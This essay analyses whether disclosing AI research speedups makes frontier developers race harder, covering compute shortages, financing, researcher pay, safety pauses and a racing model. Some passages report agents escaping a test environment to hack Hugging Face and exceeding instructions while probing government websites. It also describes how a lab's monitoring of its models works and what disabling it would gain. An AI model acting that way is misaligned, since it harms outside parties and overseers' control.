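The grant-maker Open Philanthropy faced a version of this problem in 2023, when it planned to fund better tests of language models' capabilities. According to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, it wanted tests that would bring researchers with very different starting views much closer to agreement on whether extreme capabilities and risks were plausible in the near term. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work, expected it to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. She feared that better measurement would attract investment by revealing commercial uses, or help researchers improve their designs and training. But she thought the benefits outweighed this harm, because the tests could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and let developers tie precautions to measured capabilities.

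Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them may take it even though most others think it harmful. So she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and about four pages on the projects she expected to fund, and asked whether the plan would be good or bad overall, ignoring other uses of the money.

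Thirty people replied, and Cotra published the results that November in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*:

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were more divided. Sixteen liked the idea at once, but eleven felt torn or found it complicated. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18.

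Kokotajlo, who had not yet published his change of mind about announcing milestones, was among the eleven who answered "Positive". He said he wasn't confident that the plan was good overall, but was as confident as he ever was about AI strategy. He thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but wanted to know how much new research on capable agents the money would pay for. He thought a $5 million training run on a wide range of games would be bad, but projects under about $1 million were probably fine. He was worried about the funding itself rather than about publishing results.

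Nate Soares had no idea whether the plan was good. He agreed that society probably needs to be able to see what AI can do, but feared that tests would give a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for responding once the tests revealed dangerous capabilities. If he was right, the tests could still attract investors while doing little to help anyone who wanted to restrain AI.

In the survey, most people who worried professionally about AI risk thought better measurement was worth some acceleration. The survey does not estimate how large the acceleration would be, and Cotra's email told respondents her own view before they answered. She also did not set out to ask the investors and officials whose reactions were in question. The tests she had in mind would have measured what models could do in the real world, and a developer's figure for its own research speedup might affect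 a potential competitor quite differently.

Open Philanthropy went ahead, and in a later call for proposals it wrote that it still urgently needed more demanding tests, partly because AI systems were already at or near the top score on some existing ones.

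## How tightly compute, money and talent limit the leading developers

The claim that leading developers cannot race much harder rests first on a shortage of compute, which they faced in 2026. Kim (2026) reported in *The great compute crunch* that by April, heavy users of AI tools were reaching their usage limits after a few prompts and planning their working days around peak hours. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free capacity. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, but even this wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI.

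Usage limits show that customers couldn't get all the computing they wanted, but not that researchers were short, since a developer can run out of chips for customers by giving more chips to research. The rise in rental prices is better evidence of a shortage because it means that buyers were competing for the same chips.

### Growth during the shortage

The leading developers kept growing despite the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

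A developer can grow fast and still have no room to spare. If it takes every chip on offer each month, it can quadruple its compute in a year and be at its limit throughout. It has room to spare only if it could have got more chips had it wanted them.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it can get more compute quickly if it pays extra. Compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term purchases therefore made up about half of its compute spending that quarter. A company that can add so much in three months doesn't face a fixed limit on compute, although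 part of the extra money goes on higher prices instead of more chips.

Anthropic's shortage was also partly its own choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, so it expects about a 90% chance of doing better (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). In February 2026 he acknowledged that the company was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" (quoted in taekim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*).

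OpenAI used this against Anthropic. In April it wrote to investors that its larger supply of compute was a competitive advantage, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A week later Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. (Developers often measure data centres by the electrical power they can draw.)

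Anthropic could have ordered more chips in 2025 but decided that the risk was too great, so Kokotajlo's claim that companies race pretty much as hard as they can did not describe its orders. A rival's published speedup might have persuaded Anthropic to order more, because evidence that models will improve faster is also evidence that customers will pay more for them. But if Amodei had concluded that customers would leave for the faster rival, he would have had reason to expect less revenue and order fewer chips.

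### Who uses the rest of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch AI used this figure and the specifications of the chips OpenAI rents to calculate that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common measure. Manufacturers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

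Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers with the most compute in December 2025. The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies also use their chips for other purposes.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
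| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of the total if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six, so Epoch AI's statement that the five probably used less than half depends on fairly quick installation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had between 28% and 38%. These figures exclude the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including them might add as much as five percentage points, but OpenAI doesn't control those chips and presumably couldn't move them to research.

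Most of the world's AI chips were therefore used for other work. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers train and run their own language models, and other companies use chips to generate images, study proteins or control robots.

A leading developer can be short of chips even though many exist, because other people are using them. Suppose a film studio rents 10,000 chips from a cloud company at $2 an hour each, with a year left on the contract, and a leading developer would pay $3. The cloud company would like to switch customers, but it has to wait a year unless the developer pays the studio to leave early. In the meantime, the developer bids for the few chips that are not under contract, so the extra demand raises prices immediately even though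 most of the chips change hands later.

Long contracts for renting compute are common. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute this way and keeps the same chips for several years. Such contracts protect each customer's supply, including OpenAI's, from the others.

A developer can still get a large number of chips quickly if their owner is willing to rent them out. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic had been using in December and about half of what xAI had. Anthropic also rented part of a second site and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for both, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Epoch AI suspected that the price included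 a large premium. The deal gave Anthropic much more compute within months, but the chips came from a smaller developer, so the total compute available for training frontier models grew by less than Anthropic's share did.

Even a developer with enough money can't always get compute from suppliers that are also its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's compute while developing their own AI, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the three companies might put their own needs first. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres more directly to rely less on these suppliers.

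New capacity takes longer. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and the first racks of chips had begun to arrive by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Lenders had committed $34.5 billion for the chips, to be released in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and expected to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. On that schedule, more than a year and a half after the announcement, lenders will still be holding back about 30% of the money until more chips are delivered.

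### Whether money is short

Epoch AI examined whether developers can pay for compute on this scale, using the same programme as its example, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be what limits them in the near term. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme, yet investors lent nearly $50 billion for it.

They lent most of the money to a company that exists only for this deal, rather than to Anthropic itself. The company buys Google's AI chips, called TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the investors from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, someone else can take over the lease or the company can sell the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss. Google gives similar support to about $15.2 billion in loans for five data centres.

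Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no such support and pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. So some investors were willing to lend against Anthropic's promises alone, but only at a considerably higher rate.

By November there were signs that capital was becoming harder to raise. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reported that OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing commitments of about $11 billion. S&P had lowered its outlook for Meta's credit, and a large European bank was nearing its lending limit for the technology sector. Cloud companies planned to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI.

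Tan's warning matters for Epoch AI's conclusion because Broadcom's support made most of Anthropic's borrowing cheap. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. The first deal cost about $34.5 billion for slightly more than one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts would cost roughly $700 billion at the same rate. That investors were willing to lend the first $35 billion is weak evidence that they will lend twenty times as much, particularly while Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX are also raising tens of billions of dollars.

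The shortage also affects some companies much more than others. Bank of America's analysts still thought there was ample capital for borrowers with good credit ratings and for projects backed by a supplier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its history and still had $131 billion of it. On 19 November it went public and raised about $81 billion more, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Google DeepMind can draw on funds from one of the world's most profitable companies. Among the three leading developers, money looks like the limit only for OpenAI.

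Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, so an ordinary lack of funds can't explain its shortage of compute in 2026. But by November its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, had reached $900.9 billion, spread over the years to 2045, and it must pay for some of that capacity even if it doesn't use it. It therefore limits its orders according to how much revenue it is willing to count on.

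Disclosure could loosen OpenAI's financial limit by persuading investors to provide more money. If a published speedup convinced them to restore the $10 billion that OpenAI cut from its target, and OpenAI could find chips to spend it on, its 2026 compute budget would grow by a fifth. Its research would then go about 10% faster, based on Kokotajlo's rough guess about how compute affects research speed.

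But if the speedup were Anthropic's, investors might take it as a sign that Anthropic was winning and move money to it from OpenAI. The two companies combined might then speed up very little. This is more likely when capital is scarce.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a disclosure does not automatically bring in money. It published an unusually detailed account of its research automation in September 2026, and weeks later it had found less than half of the $30 billion it wanted. It might have found even less without the account. Developers also tell investors directly about their hopes for automation. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

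### Researchers and their pay

Anthropic's staff cost an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That average covers the whole company, about 5,300 employees judging by these figures, and not only its researchers. The most sought-after people receive far more. One researcher, whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion, left after a year.

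Such pay suggests that researchers are scarce. A leading developer could still afford to hire more of them, since even at these rates Anthropic spends only about a sixth as much on staff as on compute. If Anthropic learned that a rival's research had doubled in speed, it could easily offer higher salaries.

Higher salaries may not produce more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that when the US government spends more on research, a significant part of the extra money goes to raising scientists' pay. This happens because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists changes little in the short run. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending buys could be 30% to 50% too high.

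The same can happen in AI. Suppose the leading developers together employ 5,000 researchers at $2 million each, for a total of $10 billion, and alarming news leads them to increase that spending to $12 billion. If nobody else can do the work, pay rises to $2.4 million and the amount of research stays the same. If the higher pay attracts 250 people from physics and finance, the developers get 5% more researchers for 20% more money.

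Goolsbee studied scientists and engineers across a whole country, but AI companies may find it easier or harder to recruit people from outside their field. Few people have experience of training the largest models, because few companies train them, but many programmers and mathematicians could learn other parts of the job. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic grew from small start-ups to thousands of full-time staff by 2025, though both were much smaller than Google DeepMind.

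A developer that hires researchers from a rival gains roughly what the rival loses. The gain and loss may not cancel exactly, because the researchers may bring knowledge of methods the rival had kept secret. Having more chips also helps a developer recruit. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered top researchers enormous pay and also promised Meta's AI division "industry-leading levels of compute". A developer that falls behind on compute may therefore lose researchers as well.

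Automating AI research should make the shortage of people less important. If an agent can write and debug an experiment, a company needs fewer engineers for each experiment it runs. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. Growth at that rate would multiply their use by about 4,000 in a year, so it must slow down soon.

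But agents run on the same chips as experiments. A developer that replaces an engineer with a team of agents needs fewer people and more compute. This helps a company that has chips but can't find staff, and does less for one that is short of chips. Agents also haven't replaced the people who decide what is worth trying. They did badly when METR asked them to design useful evaluations. If that kind of judgement stays scarce, researchers who have it may become more valuable as agents take over the rest of the work.

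### Whether experiments have to wait for chips

If a developer had far more researchers, or far more capable agents, it might still have to wait for experiments to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about this possibility, held in March 2024, with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that AI had replaced every employee of their company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much mental work available, but its compute for experiments and training would grow only as fast as in recent years.

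The interviewers first asked each researcher to pick a past project that had taken at least a month and say how much sooner the imaginary company would have finished it. They then asked how quickly the company would make progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years. Most researchers said the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. One said it already was, because experiments were backed up waiting for compute. The researchers guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed that they were very unsure.

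A simple formula gives an idea of what these guesses imply about hiring. Suppose that multiplying the amount of work by *n* multiplies the speed of research by *n* to the power *a*. If 900 times the work makes research twice as fast, *a* is about 0.10. If it makes research 20 times as fast, *a* is about 0.44. Doubling the work would then make research 7% to 36% faster, and adding 10% would make it 1% to 4% faster. The formula probably understates the benefit of small additions, since the first extra workers would do the most useful jobs and the last ones would mostly wait for chips. By the same formula, Kokotajlo's guess that ten times the compute would triple the speed of research implies that doubling compute makes research about 39% faster.

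The researchers thought some experiments depend on compute more than others. Small experiments are usually limited more by the time it takes to write code than by compute, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But some results from small experiments don't carry over to large models. One researcher gave the example of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that could run only small experiments might have missed this method.

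They also disagreed about how much compute is wasted. One thought that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments. Others thought that companies could get much more out of the same chips by avoiding misguided experiments or choosing more of the exceptionally valuable ones. If the others are right, an alarmed developer that can't buy more compute could still go faster, provided that its staff or its agents can find the waste.

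Five people is a very small sample. Forethought recruited them through its own contacts and thought their views were most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. They spoke before AI agents could do much research, and they were discussing a hypothetical company with hundreds of times more labour than any real one had.

The evidence from 2026 is indirect, but it fits what they said. By October, Anthropic's agents were doing much of its engineering, but METR still attributed only a modest acceleration to AI, perhaps a factor of 1.7. If writing code had been the main obstacle, that much help with it should have sped up research more. Compute wasn't necessarily what held research back, because slow decisions or poor judgement by agents would have had the same effect. Anthropic's compute was also growing fourfold a year, which may have kept queues for experiments shorter.

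OpenAI's use of its scarce compute also suggests that it expects to learn more by running experiments than its researchers could work out without them. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training and half to serving users. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Which limits bind within months and which over years

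In the three months after a rival's announcement, a leading developer can rent short-term compute at a premium, hire people away from competitors and use more agents. Anthropic's $5 billion quarter shows that a company with plenty of cash can rent a substantial amount of compute this way. But most of the world's chips will still be under contract to others, and any data centre the developer orders will not be built in time. If several leading developers react to the same news, they will also bid against one another for the few available chips and researchers, and much of their money will go on higher prices and pay.

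New orders begin to matter after about a year. Anthropic had commitments of $70.7 billion for the twelve months from the end of September 2026. If its spending on compute keeps quadrupling each year, it will spend roughly $100 billion over those months, so it had arranged only about 70% of what the trend implies. It would have to sign new contracts or buy at short notice to get the rest, and its view of its rivals could affect how much it buys. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, at least five times what it had at the end of 2025. It has already planned this growth, so news that arrives now would mostly affect its orders for 2028 and later.

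For a few years, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows, because they can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production, and Epoch AI thinks production could keep up with the developers' present growth only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

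It is harder to say how long a shortage of money would last, because lenders can change their minds within weeks. OpenAI could go from being short of money to being short of chips after one successful funding round. The supply of experienced researchers grows over years, but the shortage could ease sooner if AI agents can do more of their work.

The leading developers are thus closest to a fixed limit in the first few months after a disclosure, and may be close to one again around 2030. In between, their compute depends largely on what they ordered one or two years earlier, and a disclosure can influence those orders. How much that influence matters depends on how soon the most dangerous systems arrive. If AI research automation produces them during 2027, most of the chips that a developer ordered in response to a rival's announcement in December 2026 would come too late to affect the outcome.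 If those systems are five years away, the extra chips would arrive well before them.

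## Whether leading developers can race harder with the resources they have

After a rival's announcement, a developer may have to wait a year or more for newly ordered chips, but it can reassign the chips and people it already has within days. It can also drop precautions that take up time or compute. Kokotajlo's claim that leading developers race pretty much as hard as they can is fully true only if they have also exhausted these options.

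### Moving compute and staff into research

Suppose a developer that splits its compute evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, moves a fifth of its serving compute to research. Its research compute grows by a fifth, from 50% to 60% of the total. Kokotajlo's rough guess about how compute affects research speed implies that its research would then go about 9% faster. Moving all the serving compute would make research about 39% faster but leave the developer unable to serve customers.

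Revenue also pays for next year's chips, so a developer can sustain a large shift of resources away from products only while its cash lasts. Some of this shift has already happened, as when OpenAI closed Sora.

Developers could probably take much less compute from safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. If a developer that uses 2% of its compute for safety research moved all of it to capability research, capability research would go about 2% faster and safety research would stop. A developer would have to be very worried about a rival to think this worthwhile, though the people who decide may not see the choice so starkly.

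Developers can also move staff between projects. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but that it prioritizes automating AI research and alignment. OpenAI therefore already puts the work that matters most in a race first, which leaves fewer people to move to it.

### Trading caution for speed

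According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's precautions include monitoring its models during training and testing, which uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

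A developer that switched off such a monitoring system could run 20% more agents on the same chips. Even if all its research compute went to monitored agents, its research would speed up by only about 9%, and in practice by less. It would also lose its best chance of noticing an agent breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

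Giving agents more freedom can speed up short experiments more than long ones. Suppose an agent writes an experiment in half an hour, waits four hours for a researcher to approve it, and then runs it for two days. Removing the approval step makes the cycle only about 8% shorter. But if the experiment runs for an hour, the cycle shrinks from five and a half hours to one and a half. Skipping human review is therefore most tempting for small, quick experiments, which are also the ones that agents can run in the largest numbers.

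Shortening the tests before a public release brings in revenue sooner, but it does little to speed up research if the developer's own staff are already using the model. Checks that come before internal use do delay research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from executing code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored each kind of work as it met stricter security rules. OpenAI wrote that meeting these rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A competitor without such rules would avoid those delays, at least until it had an incident of its own.

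### What developers did when a rival pulled ahead

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a leading developer speeding up because of a rival. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety and other departments to work on AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper described plans for more than 20 new products and a "green lane" to get them through fairness and ethics reviews faster. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. According to Bloomberg, some employees who tried Bard had asked the company not to launch it.

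In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, and Pichai said this would significantly accelerate progress. So within five months Google had changed its products, become less cautious and probably sped up its research. It had plenty of room to do so, because it had already built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, and kept it from the public. Google was also alarmed by much more than a statistic, since millions of people were using a product that might replace its search engine.

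OpenAI declared its own "code red" three years later, when it was much closer to its limits. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the model had excellent benchmark results. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company would concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to the Wall Street Journal and The Information, which obtained the memo. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

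Ten days is too short to develop a new frontier model, so the alarm can at most have sped up the launch of one that OpenAI had nearly finished. Altman could push harder on ChatGPT only by taking people off other products, as one would expect at a company short of staff and chips. The memo is decent evidence for Kokotajlo's view, since OpenAI responded to a visible defeat by a rival mostly by shifting its focus between products.

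There is also evidence of reduced caution from earlier in 2025. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days, rather than months as before, to test new models for dangerous capabilities. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, so some of the cut in time may not have reduced scrutiny. But the testers thought the work was becoming less thorough.

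The pressure in that case came from competition in general, and nobody traced it to one rival's announcement. In all three cases, developers reacted to products that their customers could use. A published research speedup would threaten developers less directly and might provoke a weaker response.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have also said in advance when they might relax their safety requirements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added to the framework that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had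 really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival releases something, so publishing a research speedup would not trigger it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a broader clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Internal test results on a public leaderboard could show that a developer was in that position.

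Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. TIME reported that the company now committed to delaying development only if its leaders thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

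Under a rule like this, disclosing pace could make a developer more or less careful, depending on who turned out to be ahead. If a competitor published internal results better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would no longer be the leader and would be free to carry on. If every competitor published results far behind its own, Anthropic would lose that excuse. Even a developer that can't work any faster could become more or less careful in response.

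### Restraint during 2026

Several events in 2026 suggest that leading developers sometimes go slower than they could. In April Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only a small group of organisations. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software that defenders needed time to fix them first. Sceptics suggested instead that Anthropic was too short of compute to offer everybody a model that needed so much of it.

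Both explanations may be partly true. If safety was the reason, Anthropic could have released the model sooner, and might have done so in response to a rival's progress, but it had no such option if the reason was a shortage of compute. Either way, Anthropic could still use the model for its own research, so the decision is poor evidence that it slowed that research.

OpenAI's decisions that summer are better evidence. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities, and that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned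 reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tried smaller ones. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need more pauses (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

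OpenAI left a planned training run on hold for parts of 2026. A shortage of chips can't explain that, so the company was working below its physical maximum. If a competitor had published an alarming speedup in the middle of August, OpenAI could have sped up again the same day, without new chips or staff, just by deciding that the pause was no longer worth the risk of falling behind.

OpenAI's pause suggests only a little room to race harder. It lasted two weeks, about 4% of a year, and OpenAI kept training and testing smaller runs during it. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, barely two weeks after announcing the pause.

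### What the people inside the companies say

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers wrote in an open letter that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would let the whole field do so.

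Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did Pachocki and Kaplan, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Andrew Trask compared the signatures with employee numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These are small minorities, even if they include many of the most senior researchers, but people who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree.

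The letter's signatories described their companies' speed as a response to rivals. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. This conflicts with Karnofsky's view that most companies would race whatever their rivals did. If Gao is right, leading developers would slow down once they felt safe doing so, and what they learn about one another should affect how fast they go.

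Another signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, warned that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Even so, he wanted more disclosure, including about the pace of progress, because the public can't make democratic decisions about AI without that information. Mowshowitz, however, thought that AI companies underinvest in alignment and safety so badly that shifting resources there would be in each company's own interest, because customers would adopt more AI. If he is right, cutting safety work to keep up with a rival is a commercial mistake, though a company afraid of falling behind may make it anyway.

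In his essay of 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. He also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. Yet he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research.

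Such statements are easy to make, and critics doubt them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that week and accused both companies of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. But the statements fit with OpenAI's pauses, which required it to give something up.

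### A model in which full speed is a choice

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have shown how companies can end up at full speed even when all of them would prefer to go slower. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is level with safety research or behind it. Once that firm gets ahead, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

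In this model, a firm's profits rise by α for each unit of its own progress and fall by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. Development costs nothing, so only the fear of disaster can hold a firm back. A firm that paces advances at speed *g*, the same speed as safety.

If both firms switch from pacing to racing, each firm's speed rises by 1 − *g* and its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the danger outweighs this gain, both firms are better off pacing together. But a firm whose rival is racing suffers the damage from the rival's progress whether it races or not. If it slows down to *g*, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α, which is more than the gain when both race. There is therefore a range of danger in which both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down alone.

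Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 in one example. They measure the danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it really is.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; they cannot keep up permanent pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing; racing in every situation is no longer stable |

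The table covers strategies that depend only on how advanced the firms and safety currently are. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and future profits are discounted at a rate of 3. Pacing for ever is then worth 0.40 to each firm, measured against its current profits, and racing for ever is worth about 0.34, so both would gain about 16% from pacing. But if the firm that is slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. The loss is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

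A company that is racing as hard as it can may be unable to go faster but still willing to slow down. Speed one is a physical maximum, so no news can push a firm beyond it, but a firm that races only because its rival does could slow down if it expected the rival to do so too. A firm that paces at 0.5 has the chips and staff to go twice as fast, and may well do so if it finds out that its rival has started racing. Disclosure can therefore speed up a leading developer that is pacing, but not one that is already racing.

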